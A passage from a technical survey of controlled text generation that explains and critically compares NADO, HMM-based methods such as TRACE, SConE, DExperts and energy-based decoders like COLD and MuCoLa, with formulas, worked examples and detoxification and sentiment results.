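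For CommonGen, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write sentences from word lists, then trained NADO on 32 samples per list. NADO raised the share of required words included in the output from 87.0% to 97.1%, and BLEU-4 from 23.5 to 30.8. Given "look", "forward", "discuss" and "NeurIPS" (a machine learning conference), the base model wrote about a football player and forward who discuss a look at a move. With NADO, it wrote "People look forward to discussing the future of NeurIPS."

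Human raters also preferred NADO's sentences, though by less than the automatic scores suggest. The average overall rating rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.56 for sentences written by people.

In a harder version of the experiment, the base model never received the word list, so all control had to come from NADO. The base model alone included 8.5% of the required words by chance. Adding NADO raised this to 79.7% after a warm-up stage that trained its network on successful examples, and to 96.1% after full training. The token-level guidance can therefore supply nearly all the information about a constraint.

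In the formal translation task, NADO scored 21.04 BLEU and 0.53 for formality, compared with 17.96 and 0.51 for FUDGE. Meng and colleagues suggest that NADO did better because it learned from the base model's own translations, whereas FUDGE's classifier learned from other text. This criticism does not apply to FUDGE's couplet and topic experiments, which also used samples from the base model.

The gap may have causes other than the mismatch, because NADO had two advantages that FUDGE's classifier lacked. Its training examples were translations of sentences from the same collection of conversations as the test, and its network could also use the Spanish original. Some of NADO's improvement came from removing informal words such as "uh" and "gonna", and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle may reward such superficial changes.

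### Learning from rare successes

If the base model almost never satisfies the oracle, nearly all of NADO's samples are labeled 0, so it learns little from them. Meng and colleagues address this with importance sampling, using a partly trained NADO to generate texts that satisfy the oracle more often. They weight each text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. A text ten times as common in the new samples as in the base model's output gets a weight of 0.1, so the network still learns the base model's success rate.

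*DiNADO* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that the original NADO still had trouble with rare attributes. If the network predicts a 1% chance of success and a sample succeeds, the gradient of the loss with respect to that prediction has a size of 100. Training then progresses erratically, with many small updates and an occasional huge one. The method also needs many samples. On CommonGen, NADO included 85.1% of the required words when trained on two samples per word list, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and 97.6% when trained on 32.

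DiNADO separates the predicted chance of success into an overall scale and the relative values of the candidate tokens. Only the relative values matter during generation, because multiplying every candidate's value by the same number doesn't change the choice of token. DiNADO also keeps each distinct sample once and weights it by its probability under the base model, so that a few samples represent the model's output better. With both changes, four samples per list were enough to reach 96.7%.

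A version of DiNADO that enforces the consistency condition exactly scored 28.9 BLEU, against 31.6 for one that only encourages consistency, although exact consistency should help according to the bounds. Lu and colleagues explain that if the initial estimate is too high, exact consistency carries the error forward, and later estimated probabilities can exceed 1.

The best version reached a BLEU score of 34.3. It builds the guidance into the base model's weights, so it adds no time to generation but is no longer a decoding method.

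### Computing the future probability exactly in a simpler model

FUDGE and NADO need a new predictor for every attribute. An alternative is to build one simplified copy of the base model, in which future probabilities are easy to compute, and use it for every attribute. Several methods use a hidden Markov model (HMM) as this copy. An HMM moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces one token at each step. Once the current state is known, earlier tokens give no further information about later ones. Because of this, an HMM generates poor text, but a program can sum over all its possible continuations without listing them.

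The approach first proved useful for strict rules. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) describes one such method, Ctrl-G, which combines an HMM with an automaton, a simple program that tracks which parts of a rule the text has met. For a word list, the automaton's state records the words that have appeared so far. Ctrl-G works backwards from the end of the text to compute the chance of meeting the rule for every combination of hidden state and automaton state. If a token would make meeting the rule impossible, its chance is zero and the decoder never picks it.

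HMM-based methods therefore include all the required words on CommonGen. One of them, GeLaTo, scored 32.5 BLEU without reranking in Lu and colleagues' comparison, slightly above NADO's 30.8.

TRACE extends the idea to attributes without exact rules, such as toxicity. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Large. Sampling took about 18 hours on one GPU and training took two more, but this work is needed only once for each base model. They then fit a very simple classifier for each attribute. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1, and estimates the probability that a text is non-toxic by multiplying the weights of its tokens:

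P(non-toxic | text) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ)

Let F(z) be the expected product of the weights of all tokens still to come when the HMM is in state z. At the end of the text, F is 1. One step earlier it is

F(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) · w̄(z′) · F′(z′)

where z′ is the next state, w̄(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that this state produces, and F′ is the value already computed for the following step.

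Suppose there are two states, "calm" with an average weight of 0.99 and "angry" with 0.70. From calm, the HMM stays calm with probability 0.9, and from angry it becomes calm with probability 0.4. With one token left, F is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.961 for calm and 0.816 for angry. With two tokens left, the values are 0.913 and 0.723. (Real hidden states have no such labels.)

TRACE computes these values before generation starts. For each candidate token, it then computes the probability of each hidden state, averages F over the states using these probabilities, and multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens so far. This gives the future probability that FUDGE estimates, but it is exact only if the text follows the HMM's distribution. Decoding takes about 10% longer than with the base model alone, and training for a new attribute takes about ten seconds.

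### TRACE's detoxification results

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations for each:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs (Dist-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
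| TRACE, stronger control | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |

TRACE matched DPO, which tunes the base model's weights, and kept more of the base model's variety. It also lowered the toxicity probability of Gemma 2B, a newer model from Google, from 0.23 to 0.02.

Other parts of the evaluation are less reliable because Weng and colleagues copied most of the results for rival methods from older papers. They measured a toxicity score of 0.254 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, less than half the 0.52 that Liu and colleagues reported for the same model and prompts. The difference is probably due to the changes to Perspective API that Pozzobon and colleagues documented. PPLM's copied score of 0.518 therefore makes it look twice as toxic as the unsteered model. The fair comparisons are with the unsteered model and DPO, which Weng and colleagues ran themselves.

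They also fitted the token weights to Perspective API scores and then used the same API for evaluation. Ratings of the Gemma texts by a language model provide a partial check. The average non-toxicity rating rose from 4.39 to 4.69 out of 5 with TRACE, while fluency barely changed (3.76 and 3.72).

The classifier is surprisingly crude for such results. It multiplies token weights and ignores word order, so it cannot recognize an insult composed entirely of harmless words. Weng and colleagues measured its cross-entropy loss in reproducing the API's scores at 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. They conclude that an exact calculation with a simple classifier can work better than a rough prediction with a sophisticated one. That may be true, but the copied scores for GeDi and FUDGE are weak evidence for it. Another possibility is that avoiding a limited set of offensive words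 is enough to lower most Perspective API scores.

TRACE does not strictly follow Bayes' rule either. Its training sharpens the API's scores, turning a 0.4 probability of being non-toxic into 0.26 and a 0.2 probability into almost zero. The version with stronger control sharpens the predicted future probability again during decoding, much as GeDi does with its exponent.

### Better and more general predictions

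An HMM also carries little information forward from the prefix, because all of it has to fit into the current state. With 4,096 states, that is at most 12 bits. Yidou-Weng and colleagues give the example "they fired the ___ after just one". The next word should be more likely to be "season" or "game" if the gap is filled with "coach" than with "employee", but an ordinary HMM predicts nearly the same words in both cases.

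Learning to Look Ahead uses the base model's hidden activations to estimate the HMM's current state, then uses the HMM to predict the future text. On CommonGen, this raised BLEU-4 from 29.0 to 32.1, and the outputs included all required words in both cases. The toxicity probability fell only from 0.016 to 0.015, perhaps because it was already so low.

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, keep a neural classifier of complete texts and simplify the rest of the calculation. For each likely next token, their method, SConE, quickly drafts one continuation and runs the classifier on it. It then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how the score would change for similar continuations, and averages over these. SConE needs no training for a new attribute and can use an off-the-shelf classifier, provided its gradients are available.

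SConE was tested on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and ten continuations for each. It lowered the toxicity probability from 37.25% to 0.25% (1 prompt), while reranking lowered it to 2.75% (11 prompts). The same classifier steered the model and judged the output, so part of SConE's advantage may come from exploiting the classifier's errors.

All these methods commit to one token at a time, so a poor early prediction can leave the text with no good continuation. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) instead generates many texts in parallel and reweights them as they grow, so the decoder can abandon a text that turns out less promising than expected. Its predictors are short Python programs that estimate whether a sentence can still include a given grammatical structure, and they require no labelled examples.

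## DExperts: adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", steers a base model with two small language models and no classifier. Liu and colleagues tune an expert on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert on text with the unwanted attribute. At each step, all three models process the same prefix, and a token gains probability if the expert scores it higher than the anti-expert does. GeDi starts from a similar pair of predictions but turns them into a class probability. DExperts skips that step, which changes how strongly it steers at different points in a text.

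### The rule

Let z, z⁺ and z⁻ be the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. DExperts draws the next token from

softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

where α is the control strength. At α = 0 this is the base model. A model's logits equal its log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax cancels such constants. The rule is therefore the same as

P(token | prefix) · [ P⁺(token | prefix) / P⁻(token | prefix) ]^α

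rescaled to sum to one. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) gives the algebra in full for a recent method that uses the same rule.

With three possible tokens and α = 2, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio squared | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/9 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
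| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Token A had the highest probability under the base model, but its probability falls almost to zero because the anti-expert gives it three times the probability that the expert does. B and C have the same ratio of expert to anti-expert probability, so they keep the 3:2 proportion that the base model gave them.

Liu and colleagues describe the rule as a product of experts. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) proposed combining models by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result. Unlike an average, a product can be sharper than any of the individual models, because a near-zero probability from one model is enough to rule an option out. Hinton notes that the factors need only be positive, so dividing by the anti-expert's distribution is allowed.

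Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, supply another justification. They prove that a weighted sum of log-probabilities minimizes a matching sum of KL divergences. For DExperts, the steered distribution q minimizes

KL(q, P) + α · KL(q, P⁺) − α · KL(q, P⁻)

so it stays close to the base model and the expert while moving away from the anti-expert.

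### Truncating the base model first

Division, unlike multiplication, can produce enormous values when the anti-expert gives a token a tiny probability. For example, a fourth token, D, might make no sense in the sentence. If the base model and the anti-expert each give it one chance in a million, and the expert gives it one in a thousand, the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000. Its square is a million, and multiplying that by the base model's probability gives 1.0. DExperts would then choose D about a third of the time. Ratios like this are probably noise, since small models estimate very low probabilities poorly.

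DExperts therefore truncates the base model's distribution before the expert and anti-expert change it. It finds the base model's nucleus with p = 0.9, sets the logits of all tokens outside it to minus infinity, adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) and samples from the result without truncating again. A removed token cannot return, because adding a finite number to minus infinity still gives minus infinity. In the example, the nucleus contains A, B and C but not D.

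The drawback is that if the base model gives a single token more than 90% of the probability, the nucleus contains only that token and α has no effect. GeDi's filter instead keeps the tokens that best fit the attribute, which may be one reason its text is less fluent.

### What the non-toxic expert contributes

For detoxification, Liu and colleagues used comments from a Jigsaw competition, each labelled by several people. They fine-tuned the anti-expert on the 159,782 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on the 1,401,762 comments that no annotator had marked. They left out the rest. Both models were GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters, trained with the ordinary next-token loss. Training on one GPU took 18 minutes for the smallest anti-expert and about 14.5 hours for the largest expert.

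The expert is a poor model of harmless writing. On its own, it had a toxicity probability of 0.46, not far below the 0.52 of unsteered GPT-2 Large. Combined with the anti-expert, it lowered the base model's toxicity probability to about 0.13. It mainly serves to cancel what toxic and non-toxic comments have in common, much as GeDi's two labels cancel film vocabulary. If both tuned models give "lol" a probability of 0.04, their ratio is 1, and DExperts leaves the word as rare as in the base model.

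### Steering with the anti-expert alone

Liu and colleagues also tested a variant without a tuned expert, in which the base model takes the expert's place. Setting z⁺ = z gives

softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

which is proportional to P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α. With α = 2, the rule raises the base distribution to the third power and divides it by the square of the anti-expert's. For the three tokens in the example, the products are 0.347, 0.675 and 0.200, and the final probabilities are 0.28, 0.55 and 0.16.

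Token A now keeps 28% instead of 3%, because the base model does not give it a low probability. B also goes from 1.5 to 3.4 times as probable as C, even though the anti-expert gives them equal probability. Among tokens that the anti-expert rates equally, cubing the base distribution has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one-third. The sharpening cancels only where the anti-expert assigns the same probabilities as the base model, since P³/P² is P.

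This variant had a toxicity probability of 0.19, slightly lower than GeDi's 0.22 in the same test. But its output perplexity was 52.0, compared with about 32 with a tuned expert of the same size, and its share of distinct three-word sequences (Dist-3) fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the base model and the anti-expert is less effective.

Under the formula, that could happen in two ways. The sharpening makes the 25 continuations of a prompt more alike, and comment vocabulary no longer cancels out. If "lol" has a probability of 0.01 in the base model and 0.04 in the anti-expert, the variant divides its weight by 16, although the word is harmless. Penalizing thousands of ordinary words this way could easily raise perplexity, which sharpening alone would normally lower.

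Sharpening does not fit the diversity scores well either. It should reduce the variety of single words too, but Dist-1 stayed at 0.58. In the sentiment experiment, the variant had a higher Dist-1 than the base model (0.65 against 0.58) but a lower Dist-3 (0.78 against 0.84). Shorter continuations would produce this pattern. A ten-word text contains only eight three-word sequences, so its Dist-3 cannot exceed 0.8. Some of the apparent loss of diversity may therefore come from texts that end early.

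To avoid the unwanted changes, Dekoninck and colleagues propose a "union" operator that penalizes a token only if the toxic model gives it a higher probability than the base model does. The other tokens keep their original proportions. In the example, the operator would penalize only A, and B would stay 1.5 times as probable as C.

The union operator was tested on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum, using the base model itself, prompted to be toxic, as the anti-expert. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, plain subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The union operator lowered toxicity to 0.170 and left perplexity at 22.9. The unsteered model computed the perplexities, so they partly measure similarity to its own style, but they support the view that plain subtraction disturbs many tokens for no benefit.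 On Llama 2 13B, the difference in toxicity was smaller, with 0.208 for plain subtraction and 0.201 for the union operator.

### Odds instead of probabilities

DExperts and Krause and colleagues' GeDi look similar because both compare a token's probability in wanted and unwanted text. Bayes' rule shows where they differ. If the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of their two kinds of comment, then

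P⁺(token | prefix) / P⁻(token | prefix) = odds after the token / odds before it

where the odds are the chance that the whole comment is of the wanted kind, divided by the chance that it is of the unwanted kind. The odds before the token are the same for every candidate, so they disappear in the rescaling. DExperts therefore multiplies the base model's prediction by the odds raised to the power α, while GeDi multiplies it by the probability of the wanted class raised to the power ω.

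A probability cannot exceed 1. Once GeDi's posterior, which covers the whole prefix, is close to 1 for every candidate, it can hardly distinguish between them. Odds have no such ceiling. The table shows how strongly each rule favors the better of two tokens, leaving out GeDi's length normalization:

| Chance of the wanted attribute after each token | Exact Bayes' rule | GeDi, ω = 30 | DExperts, α = 2 |
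|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.2 | 237 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2 | about 1 billion | 4.1 |

Neither method follows Bayes' rule. GeDi steers very strongly when the wanted attribute looks unlikely and almost stops once it looks likely. DExperts responds equally to equal changes in odds, whatever the starting probability. The top row matters most for detoxification because nearly all continuations of ordinary prompts are harmless. Raising the probability of a harmless text from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the risk of a toxic one, but exact conditioning barely responds to that change.

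GeDi's length normalization prevents saturation but weakens the steering as the text grows. In the earlier example, the advantage of "great" over a neutral word fell from a factor of 190,000 at the first token to 1.4 at the fiftieth. In DExperts with α = 2, a word with the same threefold ratio gains a factor of 9 at both positions, because the rule uses only the ratio for the current token. The two small models take the prefix into account when they predict that token, but DExperts does not add up the evidence from earlier tokens.

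DExperts steers the model at every token, which suits detoxification because a single word late in a sentence can make the whole sentence toxic. This seems less suitable for sentiment, because DExperts keeps favoring positive words even when the text is already clearly positive.

The ratio also partly reflects where a continuation is likely to lead, because the training labels apply to complete comments. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is offensive, but the anti-expert assigns a higher probability to "her", which more often leads to a description of violence. As with GeDi, though, the ratio reflects how commenters would continue the text, not how the base model would.

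### Multiplying tokens is not multiplying texts

Hinton defined the product of experts over complete data items, which for text are whole sequences. DExperts multiplies the models' predictions one token at a time and rescales the result at every step, so it produces a different distribution over texts than Hinton's product would.

Rescaling discards information about the prefix. In the worked example, the three products sum to 2.06 before rescaling. If the next token were the last in the text, a product over whole texts would multiply the prefix's weight by 2.06 and halve the weight of a competing prefix whose products summed to 0.5. DExperts rescales both sums to one, so it undervalues the better prefix by a factor of about four relative to the whole-text product. FUDGE addresses a similar problem by predicting from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute.

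Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, demonstrate the difference with GPT-2. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the predictions to find people who fit both. Multiplying token by token favored bland openings such as "a" and "my", which are plausible after either prompt, so it gave too much weight to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan."

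For a numerical check, they scored 200 completions under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-text product but at only 0.090 with the token-by-token product, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is one small example without an anti-expert, so the mismatch in detoxification could be much smaller. It does show that token-by-token sampling can differ from the whole-text product that the rule's name implies.

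Chan and colleagues approximate the whole-text product with sequential Monte Carlo, the same parallel search that can enforce grammatical structures. Their method works on bytes instead of tokens, so it can also combine models with different vocabularies, which DExperts cannot do directly. However, generating many candidates takes more computation.

### Sentiment control

Liu and colleagues tuned the sentiment models on fewer than 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film-review texts. Tuning took about three minutes per model, even for the largest version. They steered GPT-2 Large toward positive text with α = 3.2 and toward negative text with α = −3.2. Reversing the sign in the detoxification setup would likewise steer the model toward toxic text, and they acknowledge that such methods can be misused this way.

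For the test, they drew prompts from web text and sorted them by what unsteered GPT-2 wrote. A neutral prompt led to 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, a negative prompt to none, and a positive prompt to at least 24. The table gives the percentage of texts with the intended sentiment. PPLM's figures come from a tenth of the prompts because it was so slow:

| Method | Toward positive, neutral prompts | Toward positive, negative prompts | Toward negative, positive prompts | Perplexity, positive / negative steering |
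|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 142.1 / 181.8 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 43.8 / 35.9 |
| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 30.5 / 32.9 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 60.4 | 58.4 / 84.1 |
| Film-review expert alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 64.3 / 65.1 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 46.0 / 44.2 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 64.0 | 45.8 / 45.9 |

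DExperts had the best control on neutral prompts, with lower perplexity than GeDi. Given the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from", the positive version produced text about awareness and acceptance of automation's importance, while the negative version produced "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent".

Negative prompts were much harder to steer. DExperts produced positive continuations for 36% of them, while the positive film-review expert alone reached 44%. However, the expert's text had much higher perplexity, and Liu and colleagues observed that the expert tended to turn every text toward films. Changing the subject makes it easier to move away from a negative opening. Steering from positive to negative worked far better, at 64%, perhaps because a positive opening is easier to reverse than a negative one.

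The variant with only an anti-expert rarely succeeded on the difficult prompts (4% and 6%). Steering away from negative text can produce neutral text instead of positive text. This matters less for toxicity, where any harmless continuation will do.

Liu and colleagues measured sentiment with a classifier that may have favored DExperts. It was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the expert and anti-expert, so the three could share errors. GeDi's guide was trained on a different set of film reviews. Retraining it on the expert's data made GeDi's results one or two percentage points worse, so the difference in training data alone does not explain GeDi's lower scores.

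In the sentiment test by Zhong and colleagues, a classifier trained on Yelp reviews found the intended sentiment in 94.7% of DExperts' texts, almost the same share as for GeDi. DExperts' texts were still more fluent, with a perplexity of 52.0 against GeDi's 169.9 and a human fluency rating of 3.02 out of 5 against 2.60. Combining the predictions directly therefore seems mainly to produce better text at a similar level of control.

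Zhong and colleagues left DExperts out of their four-topic experiment because they consider it unsuited to more than two classes. A topic such as sport has no natural opposite to use as an anti-expert. Liu and colleagues point out that one could add the logits of several experts and subtract those of several anti-experts, but did not try this.

### Choosing α

In the sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly over the range, so a user could choose a mildly friendly tone or an aggressively positive one. They chose 3.2 because at larger values each further gain in control reduced fluency more. The toxicity curve had a similar shape for α between 1.0 and 2.2, and they chose 2.0.

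The worked example shows why the gains shrink. The probability of token A falls from 0.50 to 0.14 at α = 1, to 0.03 at α = 2 and to 0.005 at α = 3. After α = 2, little probability is left to remove, but a larger α keeps amplifying every other difference between the expert and the anti-expert, including accidental ones.

The best α also depends on what a user considers acceptable text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the small anti-expert released by Liu and colleagues in a replication. The researchers lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 because this made the text sound more natural.

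### Steering GPT-3 through an API

DExperts needs only the base model's output probabilities, so it can steer a model whose weights are not public. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with Ada, a small version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through an API, using the expert and anti-expert they had built from GPT-2 Large. The API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so Liu and colleagues adjusted those and sampled from the same 100 tokens.

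Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, and expected maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293. These results are about as good as those for GPT-2, even though the expert and anti-expert came from a different model. The limit of 100 tokens evidently did little harm, which makes sense because the method discards unlikely tokens anyway. Liu and colleagues report only toxicity scores for this experiment, so the loss in fluency is unknown.

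The approach depends on the provider returning enough probabilities, and here it also relied on GPT-3 using the same tokens as GPT-2. Proxy-tuning later used the same arithmetic to align much larger models.

### Training on about 650 toxic comments

Large collections of toxic text are hard to gather, especially for a community with its own idea of what is harmful. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned the expert and anti-expert on datasets of five sizes, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens each. The smallest contained about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the full toxic set, and tuning on it took about three minutes.

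On 1,000 prompts, even this smallest pair reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to roughly GeDi's level of 0.363. More data improved the result. GPT-2 had probably already learned a good deal about abusive language from web text, so a few hundred examples were enough to bring it out.

Anti-experts can be trained on little data, which makes custom ones practical, but the experiment that showed this used the same broad notion of toxicity throughout. A narrower target, such as insults that only one community would recognize, might need more examples because the pretrained model has learned less about it.

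### Rewriting existing sentences

Liu and colleagues also used the sentiment models to rewrite sentences, with BART in place of GPT-2 as the base model. BART processes the original sentence, but the expert and anti-expert process only the new version generated so far, so they cannot help preserve the original's meaning. At α = −4, a sentence about cats playing with yarn became one about cats playing with "rotten cereal". At α = 2, a sentence about good food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which has the right tone but omits the complaint about the staff. Liu and colleagues present these examples as a proof of concept and conclude that rewriting needs further work.

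## Energy-based decoding: sampling whole texts under several constraints

Energy-based decoders score and revise complete drafts, so they can include a term that compares a rewritten sentence with the original, which the DExperts rule lacks.

### Constraints that do not suit left-to-right decoding

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story with a fixed ending. The opening is "Arnold was scared of cats", the ending is "Arnold dumped his girlfriend", and the task is to write a sentence that connects them. GPT-2 continues from the opening alone and writes that Arnold was afraid of the dark. This sentence is fluent but does nothing to explain the ending, which comes after every token the model has to choose.

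Required keywords cause a similar problem. A left-to-right decoder can put off a hard-to-place keyword until the sentence has no place left for it, and it cannot go back to make room. Similarity to a source text also depends on the whole output, because a decoder cannot predict from the first few words how many changes the rest will need.

FUDGE and NADO would need a separately trained predictor for each of these requirements. An energy-based decoder can use ordinary classifiers instead, because it only needs scores for complete texts.

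### Energy functions

An energy function gives each text a number, with lower numbers for better texts. For controlled generation it is usually a weighted sum:

E(x) = −log P(x) + λ₁c₁(x) + λ₂c₂(x) + …

The first term is low for text that the base model finds probable. Each c is a penalty for violating one constraint, and its weight λ sets how much that constraint matters. The energy defines a probability distribution over texts:

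p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Adding 1 to a text's energy divides its probability by e, about 2.7. With a single penalty of −log P(a|x) and a weight of 1, exp(−E(x)) equals P(x) · P(a|x), so Bayes' rule is a special case. Raising the weight to 2 squares the classifier's probability. For the three continuations of "The film was", this changes the shares of "long", "fine" and "wonderful" from 20%, 50% and 30% to 4%, 46% and 50%. Adding energies multiplies distributions over whole texts, as in Hinton's product of experts, without the token-by-token rescaling in DExperts.

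Z is the normalizing constant, the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible text. This sum, like P(a) in Bayes' rule, has too many terms to compute. Sampling one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the exact probability of each next token is a ratio of two such sums.

However, comparing two texts does not require Z, because Z cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, exp(E(x) − E(x′)). The gradient of log p(x) doesn't involve Z either, because Z is the same for every x. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods use these facts. They start from any text and repeatedly change it at random, under a rule that should make them visit each text in proportion to its probability.

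### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is an MCMC method that uses gradients. Each step has the form

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · z

The gradient ∇E(x) points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, η is the step size, and z is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each step computes the gradient, moves x a short distance in the opposite direction, and adds noise. The method often repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

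Suppose x is a single number and E(x) = x²/2, so the gradient is x. With η = 0.1, the downhill step moves x from 3 to 2.7. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 is then added, so a draw of −0.2 would make the new value 2.5. Repeated steps without noise would bring x to 0 every time. The noise keeps x moving around 0, and the values it visits approximately follow the bell curve proportional to exp(−x²/2).

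The match is only approximate because the steps have a finite size. The target distribution has a variance of 1, but the chain settles at 1.05 when η = 0.1 and at 2 when η = 1. Smaller steps reduce the error but need more iterations to move the same distance. An accept-or-reject test after each step would remove the error, but the two Langevin methods described next omit this test.

A more basic difficulty is that text is discrete. No word lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the energy of a text has no gradient. COLD and MuCoLa replace tokens with continuous vectors that can change gradually, but must then convert the vectors back into words.

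### COLD: updating soft token scores

COLD (Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics) represents each position in the draft by 50,257 logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each position's logits into a soft token, which the base model takes as input, as in PPLM. Each Langevin step changes the logits at all positions at once.

Qin and colleagues build the energy from several terms:

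- The fluency term compares the probabilities at each position with the base model's prediction from the soft tokens before it. If the model gives two words 0.9 and 0.1, a soft token with 0.8 and 0.2 has a penalty (cross-entropy) of 0.36, while one with 0.2 and 0.8 has a penalty of 1.47.
- A second fluency term uses a language model that predicts text from right to left.
- The future-token term is low if the base model, after processing the draft, finds the fixed ending probable.
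- The similarity term rewards words or short phrases that the draft shares with a reference, such as a keyword list or a source text. It is a soft lexical constraint, since it makes a keyword more attractive without guaranteeing it.

For the story task, COLD starts from the base model's most probable continuation and runs 2,000 steps with η = 0.1. It gradually reduces the noise so that it can explore at first and refine the text later.

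COLD turns the soft draft into text one position at a time, from left to right. At each position, the base model lists its k most probable tokens given the words already fixed, COLD adds any required keywords to the list, and it then picks the token with the highest logit in the soft draft. Taking the highest logit without this list would often give ungrammatical text, because the energy terms conflict. The story task uses k = 2 and ten tokens, which allows only 1,024 outputs apart from those that use the added keywords, so the base model still determines much of the text.

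Qin and colleagues used GPT2-XL, generated 16 drafts for each story and chose one by perplexity. Human raters scored 200 examples from 1 to 5. DeLorean is an earlier gradient-based method that alternates forward and backward passes:

| Method | Grammar | Fits the opening | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, opening only | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DeLorean | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
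| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

For Arnold, COLD generated "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which explains the ending despite the missing "a". But the average gains are modest, and COLD's score for fitting both sentences is still below the middle of the scale. Part of the gain may come from choosing among 16 drafts, an effect Qin and colleagues did not test separately.

A second task was to rewrite a story's ending after an earlier event had changed, while keeping as much of the old ending as possible. On a three-point scale, COLD scored 1.82 for preserving the old ending and 2.12 for coherence. GPT2-XL, which was not given the old ending, scored 1.21 for preservation and 2.30 for coherence. DeLorean preserved about as much as COLD (1.81) but was less coherent (1.92).

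The third task was CommonGen, which supplies lists of required words. COLD included 94.5% of them, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for keywords. Raters found NeuroLogic's sentences more fluent, scoring them 2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.07 for COLD. Given "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", COLD wrote "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients".

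Each constraint also made the text less grammatical. In an ablation on the story task, removing the similarity or future-token term raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to about 4.6 but made the sentence fit the story slightly less well. Raising k from 2 to 100 lowered the grammar rating from 4.38 to 3.80 without improving the overall fit.

COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with GPT2-XL on the rewriting task. Qin and colleagues drew 32 samples per example, so at that rate one finished ending takes about 18 minutes.

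### MuCoLa: moving through embedding space

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which represents each position by an embedding, the vector that the base model looks up for a token. For GPT-2 Large, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, compared with 50,257 for a vector the size of the vocabulary. On a GPU with 48 GB of memory, MuCoLa could handle 1,000 tokens, while a version with vocabulary-sized vectors ran out of memory beyond 50.

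After every Langevin step, MuCoLa replaces each vector with the nearest embedding of a real token, so the draft is always a sequence of tokens and needs no separate conversion to text at the end. Kumar and colleagues found that most low-energy drafts were garbled without this projection.

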